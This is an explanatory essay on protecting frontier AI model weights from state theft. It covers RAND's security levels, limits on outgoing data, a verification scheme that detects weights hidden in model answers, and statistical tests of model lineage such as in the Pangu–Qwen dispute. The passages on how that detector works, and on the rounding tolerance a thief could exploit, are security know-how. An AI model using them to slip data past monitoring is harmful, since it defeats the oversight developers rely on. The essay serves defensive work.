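# Preventing the theft of frontier AI model weights versus detecting it afterwards

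## The two approaches and why weights are a special case

A frontier AI model is one near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Its abilities reside in its weights, which are numbers (trillions of them in the largest models) that the developer set by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run or modify the model without asking the developer or paying for the training. States therefore have an obvious reason to want a copy, and the governments of the countries where the developers work have an equally obvious reason to stop them.

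A government can discourage the theft of model weights in two broad ways. Deterrence by denial uses locked-down computers, vetted staff and guarded data centres to make an attempt likely to fail, or to make it take so much money and effort that nobody tries. Deterrence by detection aims to ensure that a theft is discovered and that whoever ordered it is identified and punished. It requires intrusion investigators, statistical tests that compare a suspect model with the stolen one, and a government prepared to act on the results. Money spent on one approach can't be spent on the other, so it matters what each can do against weight theft, which differs in some awkward ways from the attacks that deterrence theorists usually had in mind.

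### What a thief gains

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI in the United States, describes a model's weights as effectively one computer file in the developer's lab. It treats access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

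Researchers at RAND, an American research institute that published a long study of how to secure weights, are a bit more careful. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes them as writing that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. That qualification matters because a thief also needs the chips to run the model, the software that goes with it and people who understand both. A major state can probably supply all of that, but a criminal gang might have to sell the file to someone who can.

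Customers use a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) over the internet, on machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or shut the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that the developer can do none of this with a copy running on somebody else's computers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A thief can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

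Weight theft differs from distillation, though people sometimes group them together. A distiller sends the target model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers, without accessing the target's weights. The resulting model has its own weights and may perform much worse than the original. Because the questions pass through the developer's servers, the developer has a chance to notice a suspicious customer and cut them off. Defences against copying weights do little to prevent distillation. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

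A developer's trade secrets also include the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, but a rival who learns these methods still has to pay for a training run, unlike one who steals the weights. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difference. In July, researchers from a security firm called Hacktron got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, through which they could read files in a large software repository. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with the repository, who said it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not the weights. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The charge concerns the interception of conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio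 Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). A hidden microphone can record people discussing plans and methods, but it can't copy the trillion or so numbers that make up a model's weights.

Stolen ideas are probably also harder to trace than stolen weights. Investigators can compare a model built from stolen weights with the victim's model, since the two start out identical, but a model that only copies the victim's training method may not resemble the victim's model at all.

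### Denial, punishment and where detection fits

The vocabulary comes from the Cold War, when the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Denial lowers the attacker's estimate of their chance of success, while punishment raises their estimate of the harm they will suffer for trying, whether or not they succeed. Snyder thought that deterrence depends on the whole balance of gains and losses the other side expects, including any loss of moral standing. Because no defence could reliably stop a nuclear attack, strategists came to use the word deterrence as if it meant punishment alone.

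*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, explains why early writers on computer security returned to denial. They had little faith in punishment because victims often couldn't tell who had attacked them. Nye himself lists four mechanisms that can hold an attacker back.

- Threat of punishment, which need not be in kind: a government can answer a computer intrusion with diplomatic, economic or military measures.
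- Denial by defence, which includes using up the attacker's time and resources, and also resilience, meaning a recovery so quick that the attack looks futile.
- Entanglement, where the two sides depend on each other so much that hurting one hurts the other. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank.
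- Norms, which make an act costly because other countries regard it as shameful.

Not all of this carries over to weights. Resilience helps a power grid that an attacker has knocked out, but when a thief copies weights the system still works, so there is nothing to recover from. Entanglement also looks weak. A state that wrecked the American economy would hurt its own, but copying a file doesn't harm the copier unless somebody finds out and retaliates, which is punishment. Norms might help a little, but Nye observes that most serious intrusions are espionage rather than destruction, and states have long spied on each other without much embarrassment. The remaining mechanisms are making theft harder and punishing thieves.

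The term "deterrence by detection" has a military origin. Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim used it as the title of a 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington. The report covered surveillance by unmanned aircraft in places such as the western Pacific and eastern Europe. They argued that a rival is less likely to try an opportunistic grab if it knows it is being watched constantly and that the watchers can show everyone what it is doing.

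In that setting, detection can hurt the aggressor in two ways. If a drone spots a column of tanks on the road, the defender can still move troops to meet it, so early detection helps with denial. Pictures of the tanks may also reduce foreign support for the aggressor. If detection had neither effect, the aggressor would have no reason to worry about the drone.

The same reasoning applies to a weight thief, except that by the time investigators find a suspicious model, the thief already has the weights. Detecting the copying while it is under way belongs with denial, because the developer can cut the connection. After the copying is done, the thief's expected loss is the probability that investigators trace the theft multiplied by the size of the penalty. Detection after the fact is therefore one component of deterrence by punishment, and without a penalty it deters nobody, however good the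 tracing.

An attacker can still suffer one loss without any government acting against them. Nye points out that when a victim publishes an attacker's code, other people can patch their systems against it, and the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive. This works even if nobody ever learns who the attacker was. For a state that has just acquired a frontier model, though, the loss is probably small. Larger penalties require attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered the theft. Denial doesn't require attribution, because good security works just as well against an unknown attacker.

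### Three facts that set weights apart

A company can stop thieves from using a stolen access key, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of its model weights. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a case from autumn 2026, tracked by the security firm Wiz, in which hackers stole an access key, a credential that lets a program use someone else's account with an AI provider. They tested the key with a single query, kept checking over the next few days that it still worked, and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, until the company fixed the problem. In March 2023, by contrast, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, shortly after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

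This is a strong argument for denial, because only prevention can keep the weights out of the thief's hands. A penalty imposed afterwards doesn't repair the loss, so its value lies almost entirely in deterring the thief beforehand and in deterring later thieves.

The owner also still has the original weights and may not notice the theft, because the developer's service runs as usual. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw the thieves who stole keys run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A thief who runs stolen weights on their own computers creates no such charges for the owner to notice.

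A company that knows about a break-in can still take weeks to learn what the intruders reached. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to Infobae, its early notice reported no evidence of access to models or training data. Nearly five weeks later, on November 9, with an outside security firm investigating, the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

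Weights also lose value as newer models appear, sometimes quickly. The Hacktron researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw that got them into OpenAI's accounts, but they couldn't get it to exploit the flaw. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night, and the researchers got in the next day, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A thief who had stolen Opus 4.8 that week would have had a worse hacking tool than the one Hacktron was using a day later.

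Because a stolen model loses value as newer ones come out, delaying a theft by six months reduces what the thief gains, even if the theft eventually succeeds. Imperfect security can therefore still be worthwhile. The same decline makes forensics (testing suspect models and investigating intrusions after the fact) less useful, because an investigation that takes a year will end after the thief has already had most of the benefit. But the decline mostly affects the lead that a model gives over rivals. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

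### The public record, and how little it proves

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the break-ins reported in 2026 don't clearly change that. The one at Fireworks seems to come closest, though press accounts describe the stolen files differently. A Taiwanese report (林 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) specifies incomplete model weights, while Inc. Russia lists model weights without that qualifier. Either way, the files belonged to a hosting company's customers, not to a frontier developer, and Greig reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a financially motivated criminal group. In the LLaMA case, someone leaked weights that Meta was already giving to selected people. Neither case involved what governments fear, a foreign state stealing a leading developer's weights.

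A clean record offers little comfort, because it could mean that defences worked, that fear of punishment deterred thieves, that thefts went unnoticed, or that victims noticed and kept quiet. If, for illustration, each theft had a one in ten chance of ever becoming public, independently of the others, the public record would still be empty 59% of the time after five thefts (0.9 to the fifth power) and about 35% of the time after ten.

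Nobody knows whether one in ten is the right order of magnitude, but silence is a plausible response to a theft. A developer may stay silent because it worries about its customers and investors, and a government may do so to protect its intelligence sources. Nye recounts that after North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first avoided fully disclosing how it had identified the culprit. Many technical experts doubted the accusation until a press leak suggested that the Americans had access to North Korean networks, which exposed a sensitive source. An intelligence agency that knew of a weight theft would face the same choice between supporting an accusation and protecting its source, and might well say nothing.

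It is also possible that few states have made a serious attempt to steal weights. Distillation and open-weight models may have given them enough of what they wanted at lower risk. If so, more states could try as soon as those substitutes fell far enough behind the best closed models.

There are reasons to doubt that denial explains the record. *Certified Safe* cites RAND's 2024 finding that security was insufficient and that even large investments might not stop the best-resourced attackers, such as states. (RAND grades the protection of weights in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers each is likely to stop.) Developers may have improved since 2024, but CBS News reports that the whole Hacktron operation took less than three days in July 2026. Hacktron reached accounts and source code, not weights. Developers presumably guard weights better, but Hacktron's researchers also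 weren't a state intelligence service.

There is also little sign that punishment explains it. No theft of a frontier developer's weights has been confirmed, so none has been publicly punished, and a state considering one has no precedent for judging what the punishment would be. Nye warns that crediting deterrence with any particular non-event requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened without it. For weight theft, that would require knowing who considered an attempt and why they held back, and there is no public evidence of either.

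## Choosing a security level for the weights

A developer needs to know which attackers it is guarding its weights against before it can sensibly decide how much to spend. Precautions that keep out an ordinary criminal won't keep out an intelligence service, and those that might would make it hard for most companies to do their work. RAND defined five security levels to match precautions to attackers, and later proposals for protecting weights have built on them.

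### How RAND arrived at the levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from amateurs (OC1) to the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). The classes draw on interviews with 32 experts. Twelve worked on information security in government or industry, fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats.

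*Securing AI Model Weights* also lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access controls, bypassing those controls, attacks specific to AI systems, gaining access to hard-to-reach data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (getting people to help). The researchers mostly left out vectors for which they couldn't find a real case. They made a few exceptions based on the testimony of several experts, or a majority view that the attack was new but likely.

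The experts then scored how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, so it understates the chances of attackers who try many times. The final scores only roughly represent the experts' central opinion, because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The researchers then put each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it is meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried about criminals but not states can ignore them.

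| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Encrypts the weights and logs who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeps weights on servers only, and hires outsiders to test its defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Stores weights in a few central places and restricts how researchers use them |
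| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Separates the weights physically and limits outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keeps the weights on an isolated network under armed guard |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers at its level, but it is less confident about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attackers at that level.

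The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about strong attackers and about physical and human attacks, which matter most when the thief is a state. The scores for states may also be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list that starts from known cases will be incomplete.

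### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 involve

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software doesn't make up for a careless supplier, for example, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

At SL3, the main goal is that very few people can ever hold a complete copy of the weights. The developer keeps the weights in a small number of central places, on dedicated machines, and staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND suggests, for example, letting researchers run any code on the weights but limiting each researcher's output to 1 GB a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model.

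RAND advises developers to be more pessimistic and assume that the weights are effectively a tenth of their real size, or less, because a thief might be content with a compressed or partial copy. One researcher would then need about eight years, and all fifty together would need two months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to collude, but the limit still depends on how well the developer controls the accounts.

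The SL3 benchmark also allows at most 100 people to use the output-limited interface, 50 to work on the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or impractical.

At SL4 the developer enforces the most important rules in hardware instead of software. The weights sit in a physically separate setup whose cables can carry only a limited amount of data. RAND suggests a total of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, but says that the right figure needs more research. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area and runs only code that the developer has approved in advance, so someone who controls the rest of the computer still can't read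 the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

SL4 also requires a large security team. RAND's benchmark is about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. At SL3, the benchmark is about two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is more. The SL4 team can veto product decisions, which developers racing each other will probably dislike.

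At SL5 the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. No more than 50 GB a month leaves the network by any means, and several people must approve each transfer. Armed guards watch the building, nobody works with the system alone, and the developer vets every supplier of hardware and software. For models that serve customers, RAND proposed a sealed device that could run a model but could not output its weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still describes what hardware-enforced protection for weights could do, and calls securing weights against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

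RAND gives only rough timings. According to the summary of its study, a developer that makes the urgent recommendations a priority could carry out most of them in about a year. SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024, and parts of it could take years. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported from the study that the measures needed against the strongest attackers could take five years to put in place. SL3 and SL4 would presumably take between one and five years.

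### Where developers stand

Most frontier developers appear to be somewhere around SL3, though the evidence is thin. Lisa Thiergart, who works for a task force on SL5, estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She added that nobody states this publicly. Her reference to the forecast *AI 2027* dates the talk to April 2025 or later, so the labs may have moved up since.

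Anthropic's published policy fits her estimate. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, Anthropic aimed under its ASL-3 standard to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. This included state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, non-targeted techniques, so the standard would not cover an attack that a state designed specifically for Anthropic. Anthropic said it expected to need stronger protection against states later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the wording may have changed.

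Other developers had promised less. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, compared their commitments with the RAND levels. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These commitments date from 2025, and a company can do more than it promises. But a government shouldn't assume that developers' ordinary security is meant to stop a determined state, because in 2025 it mostly wasn't.

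Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals or tampers with their models, and because those that spend heavily on it fall behind competitors that don't. Both reasons seem economically sound to me, and both support government involvement, through rules or money.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

Outgoing data is hard to limit when a model serves customers, because the service has to send data out all day. An annual limit of 5 per cent of a one-terabyte model would allow 50 GB a year, while a large service might send out 1,000 GB a day. A developer could apply the limit to each machine separately, but the machines' combined output would then be large enough to contain the weights many times over. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others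 thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the content of the traffic as well as its volume. It considers an attacker who controls the servers that run the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, which filters for odd text can miss. The proposed check relies on a model's answers being less random than they look.

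A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%. In one common method, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "cat" if it is below 0.5, "dog" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "fox" if it is higher. The number comes from a generator that starts from a known value, called the seed, so anyone with the same model and seed can work out which token should have come next.

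In the scheme, a separate and better-guarded server repeats the calculation. If the number 0.62 should have selected "dog" but the answer has "fox", something is wrong with the first server. Checking a text typically takes a third to a tenth of the time needed to write it, because a model can process a finished text in one pass. But computers don't always round the same way, so uncompromised servers sometimes disagree when the number falls close to a boundary. The detector has to tolerate those cases, and a careful thief can exploit only that tolerance.

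On a model with 30 billion parameters, the detector cut the information a thief could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. With a one-terabyte model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A thief who goes faster is likely to be detected, and the developer can then shut the server down while most of the weights are still inside. The check therefore provides both denial and detection. Since a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, a 200-day delay could make it worth much less to the thief.

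The false-positive rate, which is how often the detector flags honest output, is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 10⁻² (one in a hundred) in their abstract, but at 10⁻²% (one in ten thousand) in their list of contributions. Over a million checks, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, which a security team could investigate much more easily. A flag also doesn't prove theft, because software bugs can trigger it too. The researchers count this as an advantage, since the detector also helps developers with debugging.

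The 200-day estimate also depends on the thief wanting the whole file. If a tenth of the data is enough, as RAND assumes it might be, the estimate falls to 20 days. The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The check covers only theft through the model's answers, so a thief who gets at a backup copy bypasses it. The checking server also needs its own copy of the model, which must be guarded too. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme as a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 when used as part of a larger system, which seems about right.

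### Two plans for reaching SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into something a developer could build. They write for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Buildings, chips and vetting programmes take years, so this first draft mainly covers slow items like these.

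The draft's threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

Their design has a network with no outside connection. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on outgoing data, which should hold even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers go on encrypted drives. Researchers run their experiments in the network outside the enclaves. Only people with the highest of five vetting grades may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

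This network supports training, research and the developer's internal use. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user to be a developer close to automating its AI research, for whom internal use would be worth more than selling access. A developer that wanted to sell access to the same model over the internet would have to run it elsewhere, so the draft does not solve the problem RAND found hardest.

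The paper leaves other questions open. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help. If nobody can secure long-distance links against states, training one model across several distant data centres may become impractical. The chips aren't ready either. For instance, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell processors depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers don't design chips to resist physical attacks.

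Nevo wants the US government to take on much of this in a national effort lasting two to three years, covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch, and then full-scale secure data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Like the task force, Nevo wants the tools to exist in case a model turns out to need them, and he argues that developing them wouldn't in itself slow AI progress.

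### Whether anything can hold off a top state

An obvious objection is that no organisation keeps a determined, top-tier state out for long. Some of RAND's own experts told the researchers that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, while others thought that SL3 was already enough against everybody. The pessimists can point to RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, which includes US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Weights are also harder to protect than an archive, because a model has to be in use to be worth anything.

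The best reply is that weights are large, so getting into an isolated network isn't the same as getting a terabyte out of it. By contrast, an intelligence agency's secrets can fit in a few documents, and sabotage doesn't require taking anything out. A physical limit on outgoing data works even against an attack that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the limit stays intact. The thief then has to carry a drive out of the building, past guards and colleagues. This reply would fail if much smaller models became dangerous, and RAND makes the same point about limits on output.

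RAND's other answer is to use layers of defense, and SL5 calls for eight independent ones, each of which should hold even if the others fail. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all eight would fail together in about one of every 256 attempts. But the failures may well be related. If there is a one in ten chance that a state recruits people who can together get past every layer, the overall risk is at least one in ten, however many layers there are. The doubt about whether private companies can vet their own staff is therefore probably the most serious one in the draft standard.

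The choice of security level also depends on how many years the weights must stay secure. Suppose a top state had a 10% chance each year of stealing weights protected at SL5. Its chance of success would be 19% over two years and 41% over five. That is good protection for a model whose lead over its rivals lasts a year or two, and it may be enough to deter a state, depending on what an attempt costs and what the weights are worth. A 41% chance of theft over five years is alarming for a model that can help someone build a weapon.

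Nobody can check the 10% figure, because no SL5 facility existed when Nevo wrote and the people who can imitate a top-priority state operation mostly work for states. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't use. Without similar testing, a claim to have reached SL5 would be hard to believe.

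SL5 in RAND's modest sense looks attainable around the end of the decade for a model that a developer keeps to itself, if the government helps with vetting and testing. This estimate rests on a first draft and a set of proposals, so it could easily be wrong. The case is much weaker for a model offered to the public over the internet. RAND advises developers to get the lower levels working well first, but to start slow items in parallel if they need to climb several levels within a few years. For a developer at SL3 that expects to need SL5 by 2029, that means ordering buildings and pressing chipmakers now.

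### What guarding the weights leaves open

Perfect weight security would still leave a developer exposed to distillation. Inference verification wouldn't help, because the model really did produce the answers a distiller collects, so they would pass the check. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and at SL3 it recommends that developers limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and suspend the accounts responsible. It warns that these defences are less reliable than most of its other measures. Keeping a model on an isolated network stops outside distillers, but it also prevents the developer from serving outside customers.

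Ideas are even harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study from July, examines how developers could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or almost a threefold gain per year. A rival that stole a year's worth of this progress could, very roughly, train an equally good model with a third of the computing power.

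These ideas exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so they can't be kept on one guarded server, and some would fit into a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and the participants in their study rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes even for weak attackers. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. The study sets out five insight security levels, which build on the weight levels. The lowest two are close to good industry practice, but the highest two could require isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

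Those limits would probably hurt research more than weight security does, because they restrict what colleagues can tell each other. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2, to use the study's example. A state that found the weights too well guarded could try to steal the ideas instead, though it would still need its own training run and people able to make the techniques work.

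## Testing whether a suspect model was built from stolen weights

If weights are stolen, someone may later need to determine whether a model found elsewhere was built from them. Comparing the two sets of weights directly probably won't settle this, because the thief has reasons to change the stolen copy and may have trained it further, stored its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, or merged it with another model. Lineage tests therefore compare fingerprints, features that tend to survive such changes and that independently trained models shouldn't share.

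### The steps of a test

A test that could support an accusation has five steps.

1. The developer keeps a reference copy of every version that a thief might have taken, including unfinished ones. A dated record lodged with a third party helps too, because a match shows that two models are related but not which came first.
2. The investigators get access to the suspect model. Ideally they obtain its weights, but they may only be able to send it questions and read the answers.
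3. They compute the same fingerprint for both models.
4. They compute it for many independently trained models as well, to learn how similar unrelated models usually are.
5. They report a calibrated result, meaning a probability that can be taken at face value. Of all the suspects to which a calibrated test gives a 90% chance of being derived, about 90% really are.

Getting access to the suspect model may well be the hardest step. If a state runs a stolen model only on its own isolated machines, investigators have nothing to test unless an intelligence service obtains a copy. Lineage tests are more useful against a thief who publishes the model or sells access to it.

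### Comparing how widely the weights are spread

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest tests. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which determines how much each earlier word matters for the next one. This step uses four large grids of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices.

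The test starts with the query matrix. For each layer *l*, the tester computes the standard deviation of all the weights in the matrix, which measures how far they typically lie from their average:

σ(l) = std(Q(l)), for l = 1, 2, …, L

This gives one number per layer. The tester then rescales the list so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in overall size between models:

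z(l) = (σ(l) − mean of σ) ÷ (standard deviation of σ)

Finally, the tester multiplies the two models' rescaled lists layer by layer and averages the products:

r = [z_A(1) × z_B(1) + … + z_A(L) × z_B(L)] ÷ L

The result, r, is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Suppose a model with four layers has spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 2. A model with spreads of 2, 4, 6 and 4 would score 1 against it, because the pattern is the same at twice the size. A model with spreads of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would score −1. The tester repeats this for the other three matrices and averages the four scores. If one model has fewer layers, the tester stretches the shorter list of spreads to match the longer one by filling in intermediate values.

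Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents. Nvidia had fine-tuned (further trained) one of them from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and its curves were virtually identical to the original's. Two models that other groups had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also had curves virtually identical to their parent's. The researchers then tested a harder case, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each word. Its makers had converted it from an ordinary Qwen model, a process called upcycling, and its curves still looked much like the original's.

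Across twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The researchers warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion weights. A handful of known derivatives and twelve models in all are too few to estimate an error rate, which became a problem when the researchers used the test to accuse a company.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

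Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. Yoon and colleagues claim that Huawei derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The two models scored 0.867 on the query matrices, 0.928 on key, 0.939 on value and 0.973 on output, an average of 0.927. Their feed-forward weights, which each layer uses after the attention step, also had very similar distributions.

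Zhang (2025) reported that the post also cited a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had its own architectural innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright notice. Companies often reuse each other's published code, and Huawei could have used Alibaba's code without using its weights.

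Huawei was accused of passing off a reworked version of Qwen2.5-14B as its own model. Nobody alleged a break-in, because anyone can download Qwen2.5-14B, but a theft would raise the same technical question of whether one model was built from another's weights.

Unrelated models can score as high on this test as Pangu and Qwen, whose average of 0.927 looked damning next to a usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later ran the same test on 27 pairs of models from different organisations with no shared parent. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and five scored above 0.927, including Qwen2.5-7B against a model from the French company Mistral (0.931) and Meta's Llama-2-7B against one from DeepSeek (0.956). If those pairs are representative, almost one in five unrelated pairs would score at least as high as Pangu and Qwen.

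Chen and colleagues' results show that Pangu's score of 0.927 is weak evidence of copying by itself. The results don't rule out copying, because the study didn't retest Pangu and most of its models were about half the size of Qwen2.5-14B. Models with a shared parent scored at least 0.997 in the study, so Pangu also scored lower than an ordinary fine-tuned copy would. Heavy further training might explain the gap, since Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens. But none of the known derivatives in either study had both a change of architecture and nearly that much extra training, so nobody knows what such a model should score.

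The similarity of the feed-forward weights adds some support to the accusation, but this evidence has the same weakness. The only comparison is a pair of Qwen models whose feed-forward weights differ, and one pair can't show how often unrelated models have similar ones.

The dispute was never settled. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy survived. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the dispute was in the international press. A government that accused another state on this sort of evidence would be in a much worse position than HonestAGI, because it would have to defend the accusation in public and perhaps justify a penalty.

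### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues propose a replacement based on singular values. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. Their score starts from the total "energy" of each matrix W:

t(W) = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ to sₙ are the singular values. The tester computes t for every layer and correlates the two models' lists, as in the earlier test. The score covers seven matrices per layer, the four attention matrices and three feed-forward ones, and averages the results.

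Despite the name, this fingerprint is very close to the one it is meant to replace. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights. If the weights average about zero, as they usually do, t(W) is therefore just the standard deviation times a constant, and the constant drops out of the correlation. Yet one method gives the pair of Qwen2.5-7B and the Mistral model a score of 0.931, and the other gives it 0.226. This large gap probably comes from the extra feed-forward matrices or from differences in how the researchers coded the two tests.

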